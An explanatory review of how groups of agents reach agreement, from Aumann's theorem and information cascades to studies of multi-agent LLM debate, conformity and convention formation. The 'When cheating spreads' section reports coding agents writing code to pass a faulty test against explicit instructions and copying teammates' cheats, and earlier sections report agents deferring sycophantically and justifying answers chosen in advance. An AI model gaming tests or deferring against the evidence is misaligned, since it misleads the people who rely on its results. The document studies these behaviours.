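When the last dissenter in a group gives in, the resulting unanimity strengthens the case for the answer only if the dissenter changed its mind because of evidence. Economists have worked out the ideal conditions under which an agreement can be worth as much as all the members' separate evidence combined.

### Why ideal agents end up agreeing

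In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two rational people have a *common prior*, and their probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. A common prior means that they would assign the same probabilities if neither had any private information. The result holds even after each has learned something different and updated by the rules of probability. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

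The proof is short. Let $C$ be the smallest event that is common knowledge. For the first person, $C$ covers several possible pieces of private information, and with each of them that person would give the event $A$ the same probability, $q_1$. Otherwise $q_1$ would not be common knowledge. The average of equal numbers is that same number, so the probability of $A$ given only $C$ is also $q_1$. The same reasoning applies to the second person's probability, $q_2$, so

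$$q_1 = P(A \mid C) = q_2.$$

Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is initially equally likely. One person has seen a single toss land heads and gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. The other has seen one toss land tails and gives heads a probability of 1/3. If each knows that the other saw exactly one toss, each can infer the result of that toss from the other's probability, and both move to 1/2. They reach 1/2 because each uses the other's belief as evidence of what the other has seen, not because they split the difference.

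*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed how people who disagree can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their current probabilities, each updating on what the other's announcement reveals. If each person could have received only finitely many pieces of information, the exchange always ends in agreement. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), it takes fewer than $n_1 + n_2$ steps, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of different pieces of information that the two might have received. For any number $n$, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for $n-1$ steps and then agree.

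An outsider usually can't tell from the stated probabilities alone whether a discussion was rational. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved in *Rational Dialogues* that almost any finite sequence of stated probabilities could come from two perfectly rational people. The only exception is a sequence in which someone claims complete certainty and the next speaker disagrees. In one example, the first four announcements are all 1/4 and the next two are 3/4, so the two people seem to agree for a while and then both change their minds. A sudden reversal in a debate between AI agents likewise doesn't prove sycophancy, though the agents' written reasons may provide more evidence.

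### Agreement without shared evidence

Even honest, rational agents can agree without pooling what they know. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin in private and estimate the probability that the two results differ. Each says 50% whatever their own coin shows, so they agree at once and neither learns anything from the other's estimate. If they had shared their results instead, they would have known whether the results differed.

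Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense, because a tiny change in the probabilities usually makes each announcement reveal what the speaker saw. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a review of their paper on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with two players who each roll a die and estimate the probability that the two numbers match. With fair dice, each player says 1/6 after any roll. If the six faces have slightly different probabilities, from 16.4% to 17.0%, a player's exact estimate reveals the roll. But the players need to state their estimates precisely. An agent that rounded to the nearest percent would say "17%" after nearly every roll and reveal almost nothing.

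*From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2011) considers agents who each have a private clue about a yes/no question, where the clues are independent once the true answer is fixed. If these agents agree on a probability, it is the one they would have reached by sharing all their clues. If they learn only one another's preferred answers and not their probabilities, even a very large group can agree on the wrong answer, unless private clues are sometimes strong enough to make an agent almost certain.

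The LessWrong review gives an example in which two people's evidence may overlap. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, picked at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads, so each is 90% sure the coin favours heads. When Abigail announces her probability, Benjamin's rises to about 94%. It would have risen to 99% if he knew they had seen different flips, and stayed at 90% if he knew they had seen the same one. Copies of a model that read the same question are close to the last case, because they all reason separately from the same evidence.

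### What a shared prior hides

Agreement between agents with a common prior can't show that the prior was right. Suppose two agents both start 90% sure that Russia has more time zones than France. Each then finds a different clue that is twice as likely if the answer is France. The odds in favour of Russia fall from 9 to 1 to $9/(2 \times 2) = 2.25$ to 1, so after sharing everything, the agents agree that Russia is the answer with a probability of 69%. If they had started from even odds, the same clues would have made them 80% sure of France. The agents reasoned correctly, but they never tested the prior that decided the result.

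Aumann notes that reconciling beliefs makes sense when they differ because people have different information, but not when they differ because of "innate" differences in priors. For copies of a language model, what the model learned in training works like a common prior, though the comparison is loose because language models don't reliably update by the rules of probability. Chang and Chang (2026) warn in *TRACE* that agreement among a model's separate chains of reasoning may reflect the model's habits rather than the world.

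Agents with different priors find it harder to agree, but their agreement is worth more as evidence. If one agent starts by favouring Russia and another by favouring France, and both settle on France, the evidence may have been strong enough to overcome the first agent's prior, or the first agent may have given in.

### Debate among three copies of one model

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, from October 2026, Arnesh Batra and colleagues tested how much independent support is left after a debate. Each group had three copies of the same small open model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 4 E4B). The agents first answered alone, then revised their answers over three rounds, either in a debate or in a reflection control.

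The 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety. Of these, 1,700 had a reference answer, which in some cases was a behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. The main comparisons leave out questions with numerical answers and questions where the program could not read at least one agent's answer. If the questions with unreadable answers had been included, debate would have appeared to gain about three percentage points over the first vote, mainly because unreadable answers were most common in the opening round.

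| Percentage points | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate compared with the first vote | +1.2 | +0.5 (not significant) | +1.2 |
| *Wrong unanimity*, debate compared with reflection | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

Debate made the groups slightly more accurate at best, and it made all three agents more likely to agree on a wrong answer. Llama's groups were unanimously wrong on 11.8% of the questions after reflection and on 19.2% after debate. Debate also increased agreement on questions with no correct answer. With Qwen, it raised unanimity most on moral trade-offs (by 37 points) and public-policy questions (by 34).

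When groups become unanimous more often, some increase in wrong unanimity is unavoidable, but readers of the result need to know how often a unanimous answer is right. Suppose that a group's majority is right 80% of the time. Working alone, its members are unanimous on 60% of the questions where the majority is right and 20% of those where it is wrong. A unanimous answer is then right $0.48/(0.48 + 0.04) \approx 92\%$ of the time. If discussion raises the two rates to 98% and 95% without changing the majority's accuracy, a unanimous answer is right only $0.784/(0.784 + 0.19) \approx 80\%$ of the time. Nearly every discussion now ends in unanimity, so unanimity no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

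Qwen's results come close to this pattern. In a longer test with twelve rounds and 600 questions, its groups ended unanimous 99.3% of the time after debate and 83.6% after reflection. They were unanimously wrong on 13.7% and 8.8% of the questions with a reference answer. A unanimous answer was therefore wrong roughly 14% of the time after debate and 11% after reflection, though these estimates are rough because the unanimity rates also cover questions without a reference answer. The larger loss was that debate left fewer groups with a dissenter, who could have prompted someone to check the answer. Fewer than one group in a hundred still had one after debate, compared with about one in six after reflection.

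### How many votes are left?

Batra and colleagues also calculated the effective number of votes on questions on which the agents disagreed at the start. After twelve rounds of debate, three agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, depending on the model. After twelve rounds of reflection, they were worth 1.70 to 2.10. By the formula, these figures correspond to error correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 after debate and about 0.2 to 0.4 after reflection.

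A figure near 1 doesn't prove that the discussion wasted the agents' knowledge. Agents that always agree, as Aumann's ideal agents would, are always right or wrong together, so their effective number is exactly 1 even if they have pooled all their evidence perfectly. The figure shows that the second and third votes add nothing to the first, but it doesn't measure how accurate their shared answer is. The accuracy results suggest that these groups pooled little that the opening vote had missed.

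Groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the majority's original answer 73–83% of the time. For Qwen and Gemma, this share was about the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. Someone who knew the opening votes could usually have predicted the unanimous answer, and would also have known that one agent had initially disagreed.

People's estimates can also converge without becoming more accurate. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 people factual questions with numerical answers and let them revise their estimates over five rounds. Some participants saw the others' estimates or the average, and a control group saw neither. The estimates of those who saw this information moved closer together, but the group's error did not shrink, and the participants became more confident.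 The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, so an observer who took the narrow range as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

### Do agents decide before they reason?

An agent's written reasons would make its agreement stronger evidence if the agent had used them to reach its answer. Batra and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions. In cases where an agent had changed its answer, they deleted its written reasoning and made it answer immediately after reading the prompt. They then compared the option to which it now gave the highest probability with its final answer from the original run.

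| Changed answers that matched the immediate answer | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading peers | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| In the reflection control | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

About half to two-thirds of the changes made in debate were predictable before the agent had written a word. In those cases, the agent may have already chosen its answer and then written reasoning to justify it. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length barely changed Qwen's results. Replacing it with reasoning about a different question nearly removed the gap between debate and reflection, so the immediate answer is sensitive to the text before it.

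The experiment doesn't prove that the agents switched without thinking. A model processes its peers' arguments while it reads them, so it may have judged them before it began to write. The sample also includes only agents that changed their answers, which leaves out any that were about to follow their peers but reasoned their way back to their original answer. The gap between debate and reflection may also come partly from which answers the agent can see. In reflection, it sees only its own earlier answer, so an immediate reply is likely to repeat it. That reply can't match the agent's final answer, because the sample includes only changed answers. In debate, the agent also sees its peers' answers, which are easy to copy.

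The agents appear to have paid attention to more than the letter their peers chose. The odds that Qwen gave a peer's answer over its own rose by a factor of about 1.8 when it saw only its peers' final answers, and by a factor of about 3.7 when it saw only their reasoning. But the reasoning may have given away the answer, because the researchers removed only the line that stated it formally.

The speaker's identity also affected the models' choices, sometimes sensibly. In all three models, a peer with a good track record was more persuasive than one with a poor record, and the record mattered more than whether the peer was a professor. Labelling a peer's response, otherwise unchanged, as the agent's own previous answer roughly doubled the odds of choosing it in Qwen and nearly quadrupled them in Gemma. This effect was harder to justify, because the agents were all copies of one model and the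 label therefore gave no information about the quality of the response.

### Answers lost and answers rescued

Wrong unanimity counts only the failures of a discussion. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, count its successes as well. They call it a collapse when a correct majority becomes a wrong one, and a correction when the reverse happens. In one test, three copies of the model GLM-4.6 debated 200 multiple-choice questions:

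| | Right after debate | Wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right before debate | 146 | 6 |
| Wrong before debate | 5 | 43 |

Accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%, but 11 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. How often agents revise their answers is a poor predictor of whether the changes improve accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but Llama's groups lost 8.5% of their correct majorities, while Claude's lost 2.2%.

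Li and colleagues recorded 253 collapses across 6,925 debates, and more than half of them began in the first round. In the 6,525 debates that used open models, always keeping the opening majority would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections. This policy would be worthwhile only if a collapse did at least 3.2 times as much harm as a missed correction.

These debates therefore improved accuracy by about 8.5 points, far more than those in *Who Convinced Whom?*. Ties may explain part of the difference. With up to ten options per question, three agents can easily give three different answers. Li and colleagues broke ties by taking the option that came first in the alphabet, and in a subset of the data, this rule decided about 10% of the majorities. If the agents later settled on the right option, the study counted this as a correction, even though the group had no real majority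 before.

A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers counted ties as wrong, agents that revised alone were 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate as a group than agents that debated. When they instead gave each tie the average score of a random pick among the tied answers, the groups that revised alone ranged from 1.6 points worse than debate to 0.4 points better. Much of debate's advantage therefore came from leaving fewer ties. This may also help explain why Bertalanič and Fortuna, whose groups had ten members, found no such advantage.

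Groups of models that reason at length before answering still lost some correct majorities and corrected some wrong ones. When gpt-oss-20b used more reasoning effort, its groups lost 2.2% of their correct majorities instead of 3.1%, but they also corrected fewer of their wrong ones, 12.2% instead of 16.0%. The largest model in this follow-up had 32 billion parameters, so the balance between losses and corrections could be different in frontier models.

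### What changes when the agents have to agree?

In the experiments above, agents could keep disagreeing, but some systems require unanimity. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of debate systems, reports that 20.6% of them continue until all agents give the same answer.

Kaesberg and colleagues compared consensus rules with votes held after a discussion, using groups of three Llama 3 8B agents with different expert roles. The table gives average accuracy, except for reading comprehension, where the score measures how closely the answer's wording matches the reference answer.

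| Task | One agent | Vote after discussion | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step questions | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus suits knowledge tasks and voting suits reasoning tasks. They suggest that a consensus rule makes several agents check each statement, while voting keeps several lines of reasoning open. The evidence that consensus suits knowledge tasks is thin, because its average lead on them was 2.8 points and many individual results varied by two to five points between runs. Voting led by an average of 13.2 points on the reasoning tasks, but almost all of that lead comes from the murder mysteries and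 reading comprehension. On the multi-step questions, the difference was 0.2 points.

The comparison is also uneven, because only the voters had to talk for three turns before deciding. On the murder mysteries, the consensus groups did about as well as a single agent, as expected if the others mostly endorsed the first proposal. Longer discussion alone may not explain the voters' success, because extra rounds before the vote slightly lowered accuracy in a separate test on the multi-step questions.

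A stricter consensus rule did not reliably give better answers. On MMLU-Pro, groups scored 36.4% when more than half the agents had to agree and 36.3% when all of them did. On graduate-level science, the figures were 32.3% and 30.0%. Strictness helped on reading questions that the text didn't answer, where the right response was to say so. Every agent had to accept a proposed answer, so each had a chance to object if the text didn't support it.

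Agreeable agents can undermine a vote as well. Under approval voting, which lets agents support as many answers as they like, agents often approved every answer, and 59% of discussions ended without a decision. Scores rose by up to 3.3% when each agent had to draft its own answer before the discussion, which suggests that some ordinary discussions had started with too few ideas.

Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) report in *CONSENSAGENT* that sycophancy also increases the computation a debate requires, because agents that reinforce one another's responses instead of examining them need more rounds to reach consensus. For example, if A says "Russia", B says "France" and both defer at the same time, they swap answers and still disagree. Pitre and colleagues' system rewrites the agents' prompts during the debate based on how they interact. On six reasoning benchmarks, it was more accurate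 than the single-agent and multi-agent methods they compared it with.

A consensus rule can also discard useful information. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) gives a proof of this for an ideal judge who picks the final answer. Let $X_0$ be what the judge knows at the start, $M$ everything the agents wrote, and $\Phi(M)$ only the parts on which they agree. If $R$ is the judge's lowest possible error rate, then

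$$R(X_0, \Phi(M)) \geq R(X_0, M).$$

A judge who has the whole discussion can ignore the disagreements, so having them can't make an ideal judge worse off. Losing disagreements that carry information about the truth doesn't always raise the judge's error rate, so the paper goes too far in saying that the judge always does strictly worse without them. For example, a dissent might lower the judge's confidence in France from 95% to 70%, and the judge would still choose France. A judge who saw only the consensus would have the same error rate but be far too sure of the answer.

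## How can a whole population of agents get stuck on a wrong answer?

A large group can settle on a wrong answer even if every member reasons correctly and wants only to be right. Economists showed this in 1992 with models in which people choose one after another and see what earlier people chose, but not why. Experiments with dozens or hundreds of language models have since found other ways a group can get stuck, some of which depend on agents following a majority more readily than the evidence justifies.

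### Information cascades

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A group of 100 people all start out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is the better one. Each person then gets an equally reliable private clue, and 99 of the clues favour B. The one person whose clue favours A happens to choose first and goes to A.

The second person has a clue for B but can infer that the first had a clue for A. The two clues cancel out, leaving the slight initial preference for A, so the second person also goes to A. Because the second person would have gone there with either clue, the third learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision. All 100 people end up at A, although their clues together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed their own clue, the third would have gone to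 B, and so would everyone after.

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked out how often such a line of people goes wrong. In their basic model, agents take turns answering a yes/no question, and both answers are equally likely to be right at the start. Each agent has a private clue that is right with probability $p$, say 70%, and sees all the earlier answers but not the clues behind them. An agent is in an *information cascade* if it would make the same choice whatever its own clue was.

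1. The first agent follows its clue.
2. The second agent can infer the first one's clue from its answer. If its own clue agrees, it gives the same answer. If not, the evidence is balanced and it tosses a coin.
3. If the first two answers match, the third agent repeats them even if its own clue disagrees. The first answer reveals one clue, and the second probably reflects another. The third answer then reveals nothing about the third clue, so every later agent is in the same position and a cascade has begun.
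4. If the first two answers differ, so did the clues. They cancel out, and the third agent starts afresh.

With clues that are right 70% of the time, the first two agents are both right with probability $0.7 \times (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595$ and both wrong with probability $0.3 \times (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195$. In the other 21% of cases the process starts again. The probability that the line ends in a wrong cascade is therefore $0.195/(0.595 + 0.195) \approx 24.7\%$, or in general

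$$\frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}.$$

A line of a thousand agents is correct about 75% of the time, only slightly more often than one agent with one clue. If 101 of these agents had each voted based on their own clue, the majority would have been wrong on fewer than one in 50,000 questions.

This can happen without sycophancy, because every agent gives the answer most likely to be right given what it knows. When an agent follows earlier answers, later agents are worse off because they never learn its clue. Banerjee points out that people who didn't yet know their place in the line might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

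*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that a slightly better-informed first agent can even make the whole line less accurate. If the first agent's clue is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, the second agent always follows the first when their clues conflict, instead of tossing a coin. Every later agent does the same, so the line is right only 71% of the time. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, avoided this problem by having its judges vote from most junior to most senior.

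If agents followed their own clue when the evidence was balanced, instead of tossing a coin, the probability of a wrong cascade would drop from 24.7% to 15.5%.

Cascades among ideal agents are also easy to break. An agent that understands the process knows that only the first two matching answers carried information, so it is about 75% sure of the shared answer, whether ten agents have given it or ten thousand. If someone publishes one new clue against that answer, the next agent goes back to relying on its own clue. But an agent that treats every repetition as new evidence becomes surer each time the answer is repeated, and one new clue won't change its mind.

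Cascades form because a yes-or-no answer reveals less than the clue behind it. Agents that share their clues, or state exact probabilities that reveal them, keep adding to what the group knows.

### Do language models form cascades?

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language-model agents that choose in turn eventually all make the same choice and ignore their private observations. The proof assumes that the agents update their beliefs by the rules of probability, which real models don't do reliably.

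*Position* (2026), a paper on safety and fairness in groups of agents, reports a similar pattern in agents that judge applications in turn. Agents running on models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors. This is weak evidence of a cascade, since agents running on the same model and reading the same application would often agree anyway. For the same reason, the contrast between a 25% failure rate and a nearly perfect vote overstates the benefit of voting when the agents are copies of one model. The contrast applies best when each agent has seen different evidence.

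A better test compares populations that can see earlier choices with one that can't. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs in parallel online markets. The new version used 168,480 agents across 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small Gemma 3 4B. Each agent had an invented personality with its own musical tastes. It saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

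For each model, one population of 1,440 agents could not see each other's choices. Eight more populations of 720 agents each saw a running count of recommendations for each song, and another eight saw the counts with the most recommended songs listed first. A model's favourites were stable without counts, but when agents saw counts, different songs became hits in different populations of the same model. For all 13 models, when the lists put popular songs first, the recommendations of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the population without counts.

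In the original experiment, people partly corrected such accidents. In 15 of its 16 markets that displayed download counts, songs' popularity matched their independent appeal more closely in the second half than in the first. Among the language models, the match hardly changed on average when the lists put popular songs first. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, strayed about a third as far from their independent judgements as the other models did, and GPT-5 strayed about as far as people.

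The comparison with people is loose, because the human participants listened to music instead of reading lyrics and could sample as many songs as they liked. The experiment shows that a population's choices can drift away from its members' independent judgement, but it can't show that those choices become less accurate, because there was no correct answer.

### How a majority keeps itself going

In a cascade, each agent chooses once, but agents that can change their answers repeatedly have more chances to recover from a bad start. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied when such a population recovers and when it stays stuck.

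The main experiments used populations of 50 copies of one model, each supporting one of two opinions. A program repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the current opinions of the other 49 and asked it to choose one of the two to support. The agent had no memory and saw neither its own earlier opinion nor any agent's reasons. The researchers tested nine models, including Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, on 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, but a few were harmless, such as pizza or pasta.

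Let $m$ be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second, so that $m$ runs from $-1$ to $1$. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent picked the first opinion fitted the formula

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\big(b(m+h)\big)\right],$$

where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that rises from $-1$ to $1$. The number $b$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and $h$ measures the model's own bias towards the first opinion. With $b = 2$ and $h = 0.2$, an agent that sees an even split picks the first opinion 69% of the time.

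If the first opinion counts as $1$ and the second as $-1$, an agent's new opinion is on average $2P(m) - 1 = \tanh(b(m+h))$. The population stops moving, on average, when this equals the current state:

$$m = \tanh\big(b(m+h)\big).$$

Now suppose that the agents lean towards the first opinion, so $h$ is positive, but most of them currently support the second. Write $m = -s$, where $s$ is the size of this contrary majority, and solve for $h$:

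$$h = s - \frac{\operatorname{artanh}(s)}{b}.$$

A contrary majority can last only if some $s$ between 0 and 1 satisfies this equation. If $b$ is 1 or less, none does. If $b$ is larger, the right-hand side first rises and then falls as $s$ increases. Its slope, $1 - 1/[b(1-s^2)]$, is zero at $s = \sqrt{1 - 1/b}$. The largest bias that a contrary majority can withstand is therefore

$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{b}} - \frac{1}{b}\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{b}}.$$

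At $b = 2$, this is $0.707 - 0.441 \approx 0.27$. An agent with a bias of that size would pick its preferred opinion about 74% of the time if it saw an even split. Agents with a stronger bias escape any contrary majority, and agents with a weaker one can get stuck.

With $b = 2$ and $h = 0.2$ again, if fewer than about 71% of the agents initially support the opinion they lean against, the population recovers, and about 99% end up supporting the one they prefer. If more than about 71% do, the population settles with about 94% supporting the opinion they lean against. This result is exact only for very large populations. In a group of 50, a run of chance switches would eventually move the majority to the preferred opinion, though that may take a very long time.

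De Marzo and colleagues saw both outcomes when Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, the agents always moved towards self-identification. When 70–80% of them started with biological sex classification, some runs ended with each option, and when 90% did, nearly all the runs stayed with biological sex classification. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model always ended up with renewable energy. Llama 3.1 8B didn't get stuck on the gender pair.

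For Gemma 3 27B, the measured values of $b$ and $h$ put more than 60% of the opinion pairs in the region where a contrary majority can last. The share was about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the boundary of this region, the researchers took 20 random pairs per model and started populations with 95% of the agents on the side they leaned against. The populations that stayed stuck were generally the ones the formula had predicted.

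Two populations of identical agents can hold opposite opinions because of their histories. De Marzo and colleagues temporarily added agents that never changed their opinion. In the region at risk, these agents could push a population to the opposite opinion, and it stayed there after they left. The remaining agents had no memory of them, but each still saw the majority that the added agents had created.

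This fits the definition of lock-in, with some reservations. The bias $h$ was measured in agents that were shown a list of other agents' opinions, so it isn't exactly what they would say alone. The values also depend on the prompt. Five different wordings all produced the S-shaped curve, but some moved an opinion pair across the boundary. The agents' only information was 49 lines of text, each naming one opinion or the other. Small models also switch to a repeated answer when it isn't attributed to anyone, so some of the majority's effect may come from repetition.

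### Are stronger models safer?

De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because larger models in their tests tended to follow the majority more closely. But among the 13 models Hashemi and colleagues tested, those with higher scores on a general intelligence index tended to herd less.

The two results may be compatible. De Marzo and colleagues switched off reasoning or kept it to a minimum, so a more capable model's main advantage was reading the list more accurately. Hashemi and colleagues' agents judged lyrics, and the strongest models could reason about them first. The increase with size that De Marzo and colleagues found was also pronounced in only one of the three model families they compared. A fair test would give the same models the same task with and without reasoning.

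### Conventions that nobody preferred

Sometimes a group only needs to agree, and any answer will do, as when programmers choose a name for a variable. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether agents could reach such a convention without a leader. In its naming game, a program repeatedly paired two of 24 agents at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five games, and the prompt didn't mention that the agent belonged to a population.

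Populations of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds. Llama 2 70B took longer. All the letters were equally useful, but some won much more often than others, even in models that had shown no preference in their first choice.

The researchers traced how this happens in Llama 3.1 70B with just two letters, Q and M. Agents chose them about equally often in the first game. After a match they nearly always kept their letter, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched. In the third game, an agent that had started with M, switched to Q and failed both times went back to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had done the reverse went back to Q only 45% of the time. This gave M a small advantage, and every successful match on M strengthened it. Testing an agent that had not yet played would not have revealed this bias.

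In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended the game to much larger populations. They measured how likely GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B were to choose each word for every possible memory of five games, then used those probabilities to run simulations. The 11 word pairs, such as "her" and "his", had social meanings that might bias a model.

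Interaction sometimes amplified a model's existing preference and sometimes created one where individual agents had been neutral. In other cases it reversed the preference, so that the population settled on the word its members had initially disfavoured. The four models had nearly identical individual tendencies for "her" and "his", but with two of them the population favoured "her", and with the other two it favoured "his".

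Larger populations were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose with the number of agents:

| Agents | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that settled on "African" | 59.9% | 72.0% | 98.1% | 100% |

A few lucky matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, where a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides the outcome instead. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". A test with three or four agents could therefore wrongly predict what a larger group would choose.

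This result differs from that of the song experiment, in which populations of 720 agents were unpredictable, most likely because early choices remain visible for longer in the song experiment. A running count always includes the first 30 recommendations, while an agent that remembers only five games soon forgets its first partners. The result applies only to populations that start with empty memories. Flint and colleagues found that for some pairs of words, either word was stable once everyone used it, so a large population that had already adopted the less favoured word could remain stuck with it.

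In all these experiments, the outcome depended on how an agent responds to what it sees of the others, and a designer can measure that response in a single agent. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) found that such measurements can predict how far a post will spread, but not if they consider only the percentage of an agent's contacts who shared it. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it, but one that saw 20 of 100 share it did so far more often.

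### When cheating spreads

Agents also copy one another's actions, including ones that their instructions forbid. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to work around the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway. The 17 experiments involved six frontier models and 20,111 agents, though about 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

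When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The record could have this effect by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing how to do it. Vaid separated the two by changing only the cheat's label. Agents copied the cheat 96% of the time when it was labelled as accepted. The rate fell to 68% when a further line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. For those agents, seeing working code may have mattered more than approval.

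Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without any labels. One agent in each network cheated from the start. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap could exist because certain problems tempted more agents to cheat, so the experiments that varied the record directly are better evidence of copying.

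In the networks, the habit didn't last: all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. It lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

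Whether a warning helped depended on when it came. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule before the record had labelled the cheat, 20% of the agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the record already showed the cheat as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid's agents may have known they were breaking a rule, so the experiments are more about conduct than belief. But the outcome is similar for anyone who relies on the result. Many agents submit the same kind of wrong solution, and the record shows that it passed.

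### Could a population get stuck on a false fact?

No experiment here directly tested how a population gets stuck on a wrong answer. Songs are a matter of taste, naming conventions are arbitrary, and most of the pairs De Marzo and colleagues used are political opinions. Their formula still suggests what to expect if agents respond to facts in the same way.

On a question the agents know well, their bias towards the right answer should be strong, and a wrong majority shouldn't last. On a question where they are unsure, the bias is weak, and the population may keep whichever answer gets ahead first. If they share a blind spot, the bias is towards the wrong answer, and even a correct majority may not last. If $b$ is 2 and the bias towards the wrong answer is 0.3, even a population that starts 95% correct ends up wrong. But De Marzo and colleagues' agents couldn't give reasons or look anything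 up. On factual questions, a single agent with good evidence might change the outcome.

An agent that remembered its earlier answer and the reasons for it might resist a temporary majority, or it might hold on to a mistake after the majority had corrected it. Many working systems keep shared files that grow over time. These files are more like the running counts in the song experiment than the five-game memory in the naming game, so early mistakes could have a lasting influence.

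The populations in these experiments were also nearly all copies of one model. According to the formula, mixing models could help. Suppose half the agents have no bias on a question, the other half have a bias of 0.5 towards the right answer, and $b$ is 2 for all of them. The first half could get stuck on the wrong answer on their own. In the mixed population, no wrong majority can last, because the second half keeps switching back to the right answer and this leads the others to switch too. If all the agents had the average bias of 0.25 instead, a wrong majority could still survive.

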